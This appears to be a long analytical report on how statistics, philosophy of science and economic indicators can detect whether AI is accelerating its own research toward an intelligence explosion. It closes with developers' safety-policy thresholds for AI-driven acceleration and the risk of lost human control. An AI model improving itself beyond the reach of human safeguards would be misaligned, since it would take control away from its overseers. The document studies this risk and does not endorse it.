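Ho and colleagues report much faster detection. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, then fitted a line with one break. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With realistic noise, this happened within two to three months.

Earlier warnings come with a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Any test can give earlier warnings if its users accept more false ones. An index that combines many benchmarks may also be less noisy than the time horizon, which would explain part of the difference.

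Noise had the largest effect on the simulated detection times. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. The size of the acceleration had little effect, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. One possible reason for this odd result is that noise set off many of the alarms. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases for closer study. On the real scores, it estimated the April 2024 acceleration at a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm.

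A very large change can be detectable even in a short series. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, a rise from 0.9 to 4.0 doublings a year. *TasteVal* tested a break at every release date with at least three models on each side and kept the date that improved the fit most.

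The 95 per cent interval for the new pace runs from 2.4 to 7.1 doublings a year, or from 2.5 to 5.2 if the date of the break is fixed in advance. Uncertainty about the date makes the interval almost twice as wide, but both intervals lie well above the old pace. The trend also steepens when *TasteVal* plots the multiplier against the ECI instead of time, so this research skill has begun to improve faster relative to general capability.

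### Improvements that arrive at random

Better measurement cannot remove all the uncertainty, because progress depends partly on luck. Li and colleagues study this with a version of the fully automated research model in which improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits, and each multiplies capability by 1 + h. They arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where A is capability and ε = λ − β.

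With Chan and colleagues' values, ε is 0.39. If each improvement doubles capability, it also multiplies the arrival rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31. The natural logarithm of that factor is

ℓ = ε·log(1 + h) = 0.27

which is the rise in the log-rate per improvement. Smaller improvements raise the rate by less. For improvements of 1 per cent, ℓ is only 0.0039.

With randomness, the model still reaches a singularity only if r is above 1, but the date varies. When each improvement is a doubling and the initial pace is equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity arrives after 19 months on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes before 9.7 months and a 5 per cent chance that it comes after 31.9. When each improvement is 1 per cent, short and long waits mostly cancel out, and the same range is only 15.5 to 17.9 months.

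Li and colleagues then ask how soon an observer could recognise the acceleration. The observer records the first n waiting times, then makes a single choice between two hypotheses. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means steady exponential progress, or the rate rises by a factor of e^ℓ after each improvement.

A single wait is weak evidence, because its standard deviation is as large as its mean. Under the accelerating hypothesis, the rate after k improvements is e^(kℓ) times the starting rate. A standard way to measure the expected evidence is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the true hypothesis than under the other one. For the wait after k improvements, its average is

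kℓ − 1 + e^(−kℓ) ≈ (kℓ)²/2

when kℓ is small. The squares of the whole numbers up to n add up to about n³/3, so all n waits together provide evidence of about ℓ²n³/6. A given error rate requires a fixed amount of evidence, so ℓ²n³ must reach a fixed value, and n therefore grows as ℓ^(−2/3).

The constant follows from the spread of the evidence. For small ℓ and large n, the total is roughly normal, with a mean of ℓ²n³/6 and a variance of ℓ²n³/3. To keep both kinds of error at 5 per cent, the mean must be 1.645 standard deviations from zero, which gives

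n ≈ 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3)

If ℓ is one eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements. The same scaling applies to the trend test. When models appear at a constant rate, the standard error of a slope fitted to n models shrinks as n^(−3/2), so a change half as large takes 1.6 times as long to detect. This is why the years needed rise from 0.9 to 1.4 in the earlier table.

### How much time remains

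The formula is accurate only for small ℓ. When each improvement doubles capability, it gives 7.6, whereas the exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 9. Their results for four sizes of improvement follow, with times in months. Growth in capability is calculated from the size and number of improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Growth in capability by then | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left (5 to 95 per cent range) | Time left as a share of the initial expectation |
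|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) | 60% |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 1% |

The observer needs fewer large improvements than small ones to detect acceleration, but waits much longer for them. Each doubling-sized improvement divides the expected remaining time by 1.31. After nine, about 9 per cent of the original 19 months remains, or seven weeks. When progress comes in many small steps, the observer collects enough evidence while most of the time is still left.

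Even an observer who has detected the acceleration and knows every parameter cannot predict the date of the singularity precisely. Relative to its average, the remaining time is as uncertain near the singularity as at the start. If each improvement is a doubling, the 5 to 95 per cent range for the remaining time is always 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing a twelve-month safeguard before the singularity, work must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Their example starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that target.

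### The ideal observer and a real one

Li and colleagues deliberately give their observer every advantage. The observer knows the baseline rate and the exact value of ℓ, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Any acceleration begins with the first record, so the observer doesn't have to work out when it started. The observer also decides only once. Testing again after each improvement would create more chances of a false alarm and require a stricter rule.

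If the observer does not know the baseline rate, they have to use the early waits as the baseline for the later ones. The evidence then depends on how far each k lies from the average k, and those squared distances add up to about n³/12 instead of n³/3. The same n therefore gives a quarter as much evidence, so the observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements (4^(1/3)). Li and colleagues suggest this factor but have not proved it. If it holds for doubling-sized improvements, the observer needs about 14 instead of nine, and by then only about two weeks of the expected 19 months are left.

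Real improvements are also hard to count. Li and colleagues mention the 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 improvements, but none of these figures measures how much the results advance AI research.

The public sees far less than a complete list of improvements. A typical new model combines many changes to data, algorithms and training, and the developer publishes only some of them. A summary of the improvements, such as a list of model releases, cannot reveal acceleration earlier than the complete list would. Other information, such as internal measurements of researchers' productivity, might.

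The model also assumes that improvements are independent and never make a system worse. Like Chan and colleagues' equation, it leaves out deployment delays and limits on compute and data. All the detection times depend on the size of an improvement, which has no direct counterpart in published data. The calculated dates are therefore not forecasts. The cube-root law is more useful as a guide to how quickly the need for data grows when the effect is small.

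### Why a test needs a smallest effect

A researcher might want to test whether there is any acceleration, without specifying its size. Li and colleagues show that no test with a fixed sample size can do this reliably. As ℓ approaches zero, the waiting times under acceleration become statistically indistinguishable from those under steady progress. If the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, its chance of detecting the acceleration also falls towards 5 per cent. A larger sample makes it possible to detect smaller accelerations, but some will always be too small to detect reliably.

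The researcher therefore has to choose a smallest effect of interest, based on what the result is for, before working out how much data to collect. In the random model this is a minimum value of ℓ, and in the trend test it is a minimum rise in doublings a year.

Even a tenfold rise in pace within 17 months is hard to detect in time. Suppose a researcher could measure software efficiency eight times a year, with errors of half a doubling, and that efficiency grows steadily for a year and then follows Chan and colleagues' path, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After twelve months on this path, progress is 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and the model's singularity is seven months away. But the slope fitted to those twelve months is only 1.2 doublings a year higher than the slope for the steady year, because most of the acceleration comes late. The two-year trend test would have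 about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the acceleration.

That probability would rise to about 50 per cent if the researcher knew the old pace exactly. Halving the measurement error would raise it to about 80 per cent even without that knowledge. The researcher would need 32 measurements a year instead of eight to get the same improvement.

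## When a null result counts against the hypothesis

Suppose a researcher compares two successive years of METR's time-horizon series and finds that the pace has risen by 0.3 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.87, which is far from statistically significant. A sceptic might report that AI progress is not accelerating, while a believer might say that there were too few data to show it. To judge who is right, the researcher needs to know how large an acceleration the hypothesis predicts and how likely the test was to detect an acceleration of that size.

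### What a failed prediction refutes

Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that an observation supports a theory only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not accept the theory would have expected something else. His example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicts that starlight passing the Sun bends about twice as much as Newtonian reasoning implies. If astronomers had found no bending during the eclipse of 1919, that would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. "AI progress will stay fast" is not a risky prediction, because anyone who extends the current trend expects it too. The calibration by Chan and colleagues is risky because it predicts how much less time each halving of training compute should take than the last.

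The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need auxiliary assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they revise enough of the others.

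Suppose a model with strong feedback predicts that the ECI will gain 25 points in a year, and the index gains only 15. The feedback may be absent, but the prediction also depends on the assumptions that the index tracks research skill, that staff and chips keep growing at their old pace, and that improvements reach researchers within a few months. Anyone who blames one of these assumptions should be able to check it separately, for instance by looking at chip purchases.

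In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by changing auxiliary assumptions, but he asked whether the change predicts anything new. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and explaining the orbit required Einstein's theory. Both assumptions were reasonable when he made them, because each predicted a new planet in a place astronomers could check.

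If the ECI shows no acceleration, a defender of self-sustaining acceleration might say that it is so far limited to research skills, which the index barely covers. This is a good defence if it comes with a forecast, such as that the yearly gain on research tasks will double by a stated date. Without a forecast, it only explains away the failure. Sceptics do the same when they raise the ceiling of an S-curve each time a new model exceeds it.

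### What a null can rule out

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. How severe a test is depends on the claim, so the same null result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

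The baseline pace in the example is 2.8 doublings a year. If the pace had doubled, the estimated rise would have exceeded the observed 0.3 in 99.8 per cent of cases. The null result is therefore excellent evidence that the pace did not double. The table gives the same calculation for smaller rises.

| Claim about the change in pace | Chance of a larger estimate than 0.3 if the true rise were exactly at the limit |
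|---|---|
| It rose by less than 10 per cent | 49% |
| It rose by less than 25 per cent | 68% |
| It rose by less than 50 per cent | 90% |
| It less than doubled | 99.8% |

Researchers can use an equivalence test to decide whether a null result counts against the hypothesis. The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, whereas in an ordinary test it is that there is no effect. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to check that a generic medicine works like the original, where a difference in either direction would matter. Here only a rise matters, so one limit is enough. To reject the null hypothesis of the equivalence test at the 5 per cent level, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors has to be below the smallest effect of interest.

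In the example, that sum is 0.3 + 1.43 = 1.73 doublings a year. The data rule out the smallest effect of interest if it is a doubling of the pace, which adds 2.8, but not if it is a 50 per cent rise, which adds 1.4. The next table keeps 1.4 as the smallest effect of interest and shows how the two kinds of test combine.

| Estimated rise | Standard error | Significant rise? | Rise of 1.4 ruled out? | Reading |
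|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.87 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | No | Yes | Counts against the hypothesis |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Real, but too small to matter |
| 3.0 | 0.87 | Yes | No | Supports the hypothesis of an acceleration |

The first two rows have the same estimate, and both would be null results in an ordinary test, but only the second gives a reason to drop the hypothesis. People on both sides tend to forget the case in the third row, where progress has sped up but by too little to matter for planning safeguards.

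An equivalence test can also lack power. If the standard error is 0.87 and the pace has not changed, the researcher would rule out a doubling 94 per cent of the time but a 50 per cent rise only 49 per cent of the time. A study of this size can therefore show whether the pace of progress has doubled, but it will often fail to show whether a smaller change has occurred.

### How far a null should move belief

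Bayes' rule shows how much a null should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives the hypothesis a probability of 30 per cent, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such cases, the hypothesis is true in 300 and false in 700. A test with 30 per cent power misses 210 of the 300 true cases and correctly finds nothing in 665 of the 700 false ones. After a null, the probability is

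210/(210 + 665) = 24 per cent

With 90 per cent power, the test misses only 30 true cases, and the probability that the hypothesis is true after a null result falls to 30/(30 + 665), or 4 per cent. The table applies the rule to the two-year trend test, using the test's power to detect accelerations of different sizes.

| Rise in pace that the hypothesis predicts | Power | Belief after a null | Belief after a detection |
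|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6% | 30% | 34% |
| 25 per cent | 13% | 28% | 53% |
| 50 per cent | 37% | 22% | 76% |
| 100 per cent | 90% | 4% | 89% |

A null result can nearly rule out a hypothesis that predicts a doubling while providing almost no evidence against one that predicts a 10 per cent rise. Null results from weak tests add up slowly. Seven or eight independent tests with 30 per cent power must all return nulls to lower belief in a hypothesis as much as a single null from a test with 90 per cent power. Analyses of the same METR data are not independent, so several papers that all find nothing in that series may count for little more than one.

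Duhem's problem fits into the same calculation. Suppose the prediction depends on four auxiliary assumptions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all four hold is only 66 per cent. If any of them fails, assume that the test gives a positive result only at its false-alarm rate. The power then drops from 90 to about 61 per cent, and a null result lowers belief in the hypothesis from 30 to 15 per cent, rather than to 4 per cent. A researcher who wants a null result to count should therefore check the assumptions as well as collect more data.

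### "Not yet"

Believers in an intelligence explosion can explain every null result so far. They hold that the feedback becomes strong enough only when AI systems do nearly all of the research, which AI systems do not yet do. If they are right, a test today has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing whether the hypothesis is true or false, so a null result leaves belief in the hypothesis at 30 per cent. This explanation is logical, because Eth and Davidson have always made their claim about what happens after full automation. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues also puts the feedback at a little over half of the required strength, which implies that nobody should see self-sustaining acceleration now.

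People who said last year that the acceleration had begun can respond to a null result by saying that it will come later, but they can't remain as confident in the hypothesis as they were. Suppose their initial 30 per cent credence was split evenly between a version in which acceleration has already begun and one in which it begins later. A null result from a test with 90 per cent power lowers the first version from 15 to about 2 per cent and raises the second only from 15 to 17, so credence in the hypothesis as a whole falls to 19 per cent.

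A hypothesis can legitimately include a threshold if its defenders name the threshold before the test, outsiders can measure whether developers have crossed it, and the defenders say when they expect the crossing and how soon afterwards the effect should appear. The condition derived by Cunningham and colleagues, that each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent, is a good start. A threshold such as "once the models are capable enough" can't be tested, because defenders could take any steady progress as proof that the models are not yet capable enough.

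Unlike the other requirements, the date tests only the forecast of when full automation will arrive. A claim about what happens after full automation can be true even if full automation comes decades later than its defenders expected, so a missed date discredits their forecast but leaves the mechanism untested. Still, the mechanism gains no support during each postponement, and if defenders never give a date, even their forecast cannot be shown to be wrong.

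Present data can still be informative when the threshold lies in the future. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, the chain reaction could not sustain itself until the pile reached a critical size. The team measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, saw the pile approach the critical point, and predicted closely how many layers they would need. A comparable forecast for AI would specify how the estimated feedback strength should rise over the next few years. If that estimate stayed near half of the required value while the ECI kept rising by 15 points a year, that would count against an explosion at the next level of capability, even though AI had not yet reached the threshold.

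Even after full automation, a defender could reasonably ask for some patience. Under the illustrative distribution of Li and colleagues, r exceeds 1 with a probability of 0.743, and the model's singularity then has a 0.150 chance of taking more than five years. After five years without a singularity, the probability that r exceeds 1 is

0.743 × 0.150/(0.743 × 0.150 + 0.257) = 0.30

The probability of the hypothesis falls from 74 to 30 per cent, so someone who began with this distribution could not yet dismiss the hypothesis. After ten years the probability would be about 18 per cent.

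Capability would still grow a great deal in five years without a singularity. The model starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, which, if held steady, would increase software quality about 10,000-fold over that time. Five years without a singularity would still be consistent with an r between 1 and about 1.11. At an r of 1.05, progress would be almost twice as fast by the end as at the start, and an observer with decent measurements of efficiency could detect the change without waiting for a singularity. At 1.01, it would be only 10 per cent faster. An r that close to 1 is very hard to rule out, but it also makes little difference to anyone planning safeguards for those five years.

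### A loss curve that could not have bent

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) concludes that the record up to 2025 refutes the core mechanism of the intelligence explosion. His main evidence is a chart for 2012 to 2025 in which the loss of AI models (their error in predicting text) falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Dashed lines show the sudden drop he expects from a fast takeoff, but the solid line has no such drop.

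By the paper's own account, though, the solid line is not a plot of measured losses. El Louadi took the growth of training compute C from Epoch AI's data and converted it into a predicted loss L with the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. If compute grows at a constant rate g, this gives

L = k·C^(−α) and C = C₀·e^(gt), and therefore log L = constant − αg·t

which is a straight line in t, whatever AI systems contribute to research. With an exponent α of about 0.05, roughly the value that Kaplan and colleagues found, and compute growing fourfold a year, the line falls by 6.7 per cent every year. If AI systems had made algorithms improve ten times as fast in 2025, the line would look exactly the same. It could have bent only if compute had changed pace, and that would not have shown that AI was improving itself. A straight line was certain under either hypothesis, so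 it leaves a prior of 30 per cent at 30 per cent.

El Louadi reads the straight line as confirmation that progress depends entirely on resources people control, but the calculation assumes this from the start. A real test would plot measured losses on a fixed text against release dates. If algorithms made compute three times as effective each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the loss under the same law would fall by about 12 per cent a year. If algorithmic progress then doubled its pace, the loss would fall by about 16 per cent a year. A few years of good data would show this change, but developers rarely publish comparable losses.

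He also rejects the threshold defence because scaling laws are smooth over more than six orders of magnitude of compute. But a scaling law describes how loss depends on compute for a given training method. Self-improvement would show up as better methods arriving at shorter intervals, and each new method could still have a smooth scaling law.

A second chart compares research spending, which rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. They had to shrink whether or not progress was speeding up, because GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020, and four more years of 16-point gains would have taken the best model past the maximum of 100.

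This chart rests on the prediction that each improvement should need less human and computational effort as AI systems take over the work. That would be a risky prediction, but the hypothesis doesn't imply it for the years in question. In the Jones model, a research effort run mainly by people has to keep growing to sustain steady progress, however large r is. Both sides should therefore have expected the required effort to rise up to 2025.

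The paper also contains more relevant evidence. El Louadi says that every experiment designed to produce self-improvement has brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. If those experiments had used systems able to do most AI research, their failure would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. His example is OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose gains he says level off after a few extra reasoning steps. But a model that reasons for longer about a question is not building a successor. He also cites a report on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, to support the claim that self-improvement has not been observed. But Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent, which is a feedback loop, though a very weak one.

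El Louadi's strongest argument may be that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. He thinks this calls for a Bayesian update towards scepticism. It does count against early dates. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and they didn't. But it is weak evidence about what will happen once AI systems can do AI research, because they could do almost none of it for nearly all of those sixty years. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration, which is a fair reading of his evidence and a much weaker claim than that the hypothesis is false.

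### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus derived his tests from a growth model. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), he wanted the tests to be repeated as new data arrived, so that researchers could use the data to decide between outcomes he had described beforehand. The results discussed here are from the revised version (Nordhaus 2017), and the journal version is Nordhaus (2021).

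In the model, an economy produces output Y from labour and capital, and computers and software make capital more productive at a constant rate h. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily capital can replace labour. If it is above 1, capital gradually takes over production. Output then approaches c·A·K, where K is the capital stock, A its productivity and c a constant. With a savings rate s, output grows at the rate

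h + s·c·e^(ht), taking A = e^(ht)

which rises for ever. Output is still finite at every date, so in Ord's terms growth is super-exponential without being singular. Nordhaus counts the singularity as having arrived when the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, with capital improving by 10 per cent a year, constant labour and an elasticity of 1.25, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

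In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of regularly updated AI indicators. Its tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and explains why it drops the others. It uses fixed statistical rules to rate each data series as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of an economic transformation.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, 1 July 2026 |
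|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped, hard to measure consistently |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative, peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Positive, but 80 per cent only around 2100 | Strong |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped, direction unclear |
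| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild in two series, strong in one |
| Unmeasured gains show up as productivity in other industries | Negative up to 2014 | Dropped until a measure is ready |

A separate test of consumer demand was also negative. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Nordhaus notes that even the opposite pattern could not have led to a singularity.

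*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, counts four of the six predictions as rejected because the estimates have the opposite sign. The 2017 version is milder, with three negative results and one ambiguous one. Both counts give every test equal weight, although some tests are much more severe than others.

The capital-output test is the weakest, because a falling ratio is poor evidence against a singularity. The Stanford researchers point out that when capital alone drives growth, each unit of it may produce more and more output, so the ratio could fall. Nordhaus's own equation implies the same, because output per unit of capital approaches c·A, which keeps growing. Statisticians adjust capital for quality, but even in fully quality-adjusted units the ratio would rise towards a limit and not accelerate for ever.

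The elasticity test depends on an auxiliary assumption that the newer model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does not need. In that model, machines become more productive as the economy accumulates data, and output becomes infinite in finite time even if capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. Data and capital have to accumulate together, since either alone gives only finite growth. An elasticity below 1 today would therefore count against Nordhaus's mechanism but not against this one.

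The two most useful tests concern productivity and capital's share of income, and we can calculate what they should have shown if the singularity were near. In a model with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. In Nordhaus's simulation, (σ − 1)/σ is 0.2. If capital improves by 10 per cent a year and its quantity grows by 3 to 5 per cent, a capital share of 40 per cent should rise by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year. The measured rise since 2000 is close to 0.5 points a year. On the capital-share test alone, the US economy looks rather like one heading for a singularity within the century.

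Productivity growth is evidence against that version. In the same example, total factor productivity growth (output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) should be 40 per cent of 10 per cent, or 4 per cent a year. Between 2000 and 2014 it was 1.0 per cent a year. The model matches this figure if capital improves by only 2.5 per cent a year, but capital's share then takes well over a century to reach 80 per cent. This is a fairly severe test, and it rules out a near singularity of Nordhaus's kind but not a remote one, which agrees with his conclusion that the singularity is "not near".

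The acceleration in Nordhaus's model comes from accumulating capital that improves at a steady rate, rather than from AI speeding up AI research. His tests could detect that research feedback only if faster AI progress reached the national accounts soon after it began. At the end of 2025 the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30 billion, roughly a thousandth of US output. If it tripled in a year, it would add 0.2 per cent to output, which is hard to see among ordinary fluctuations. The feedback could therefore already be strong inside AI companies while productivity statistics showed no sign of it. These statistics are better suited to testing whether an explosion in AI research has transformed the economy than to detecting its start.

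### Claims that acceleration has been confirmed

The same standards apply to positive results. Two series in the Stanford tracker, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, count as strong evidence of transformation. To rate a series, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020 and simulate how the series might have continued if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value higher than 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and a value higher than 80 to 95 per cent of them counts as mild evidence.

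Under this rule, a series can get the top rating just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010. The researchers chose the rule deliberately because they regard the persistence of a trend as evidence. But according to the tracker, both strong series are continuing long upward trends, so they would probably have received the same rating if modern AI had changed nothing. The rating is therefore consistent with a transformation, but it is not a severe test for one.

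Six of the twelve series rate as mild or strong, while we would expect about two or three to do so by chance if every underlying trend had gone flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks because several series overlap. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated real interest rates as neutral, and they have since moved up to mild. Expectations of rapid growth would raise interest rates, but so would heavy government borrowing. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

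Someone who watches twelve independent series, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simple detection method of Ho and colleagues has a 38 per cent false-alarm rate, so even if it had 90 per cent power, an alarm would raise a belief from 30 per cent to only about 50 per cent.

A solid positive result can also support a narrower claim than its headline suggests. Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI supports the claim that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but it did not severely test whether the pace keeps rising.

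*TasteVal* is a harder case for sceptics. It reports a sharp speed-up in its measure of research taste, which would have been very unlikely if that skill had kept improving at its old rate. But the speed-up is evidence of self-improvement only if it would also have been unlikely had developers just spent more on training models for research, and the measure does not distinguish self-improvement from extra spending.

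## Fixing the decision rule in advance

*TasteVal* found a steep rise in research taste, which would be easier to interpret if someone had written down beforehand how large a rise, over how many months, would count as acceleration. The leading AI developers have put such rules into their safety policies, which call for stronger safeguards if acceleration occurs.

### Five times the trend for three months

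*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares three companies' policies. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, but gives no number. OpenAI's requires models to repeatedly improve, over several months, by as much as they did from o1 to o3, each time in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's requires double the progress the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and a plausible case that automated research caused much of the increase.

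The paper proposes a rule that all three companies could accept, which requires progress to be at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Applying it takes three steps.

1. Measure progress with the ECI, which stays usable as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated.
2. Fit a straight line to one company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The slope of this line is the baseline.
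3. Take the company's newest record-setting model and an earlier one that is at least three months older. Divide the gain in points by the time between them, and compare the result with five times the baseline.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model is Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between the two models, a pace of 43.6 points a year. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a baseline of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of that pace to the baseline is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

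That verdict depends on the baseline period, which the paper's decision rule leaves open. Epoch AI's public index rose by only 8.3 points a year before April 2024. If Anthropic's version had risen at that rate, a baseline from those years would give a ratio of 5.3, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. This comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks.

The paper also calculates that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds require the same additional progress. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace for a year, which adds one year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for three months, which also adds one year (4 × 0.25 = 1). The common rule tests only speed, so a company that kept up four times its normal pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without triggering it.

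In return, the rule rarely gives a false alarm. If we assume each score has an error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of 2.8 points. At the baseline pace, a company gains about 4 points in three months, and the rule requires 20, so chance would have to add 16. A twofold rule applied over three months would require only 8 points, and noise would add the other 4 about 7 per cent of the time. Anthropic's criterion therefore needs a full year of data.

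The rule does not distinguish between causes of faster progress. The paper suggests checking whether training or experimental compute has also jumped, but argues that faster progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause. That is reasonable for a safety policy, but someone testing whether AI is speeding up AI research also needs to know the cause.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

In the example Anthropic's policy gives of this doubling, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring growth of about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

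On the index, a positive result would have been easy to recognise. At twice the baseline pace, the score would rise from Opus 4.5's 145 to about 178 by 24 November 2026. Mythos Preview was already 10 points ahead of the baseline path in April, so 1.6 times the baseline pace from then on would have been enough to reach 178 on time. However, one exceptional model is not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1 point above the line through the earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence of a return to the old pace, because Opus 4.7 did not set a record.

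The cause of the jump is much harder to establish. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, and it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly.

Interviews are a poor way to determine whether AI made a large contribution. Anthropic questioned its own staff after the event, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. Interviews about the main advances can also miss help that was spread over thousands of small tasks. Under the policy, a large AI contribution need only be plausible, so the company should count a case as positive unless it can show that AI's part was small.

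In July 2026 Anthropic reached another negative finding, that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The model's system card reports the path of Anthropic's index and internal measures of research. It describes the model as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. But a model could double every researcher's output and still be unable to do any of their jobs alone, so whether it can replace researchers is a separate question from whether it speeds them up.

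An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had chosen those employees at random and all 16 had answered no, as many as 17 per cent of the staff could have disagreed.

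Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal evidence instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that the report does not separate gains due to self-improvement from those due to compute, data and human research. An outsider can therefore check the first half of Anthropic's criterion against a public index, but has to take the company's word for the second half.

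### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 both companies published figures on automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

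IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then analyzed how staff did these tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

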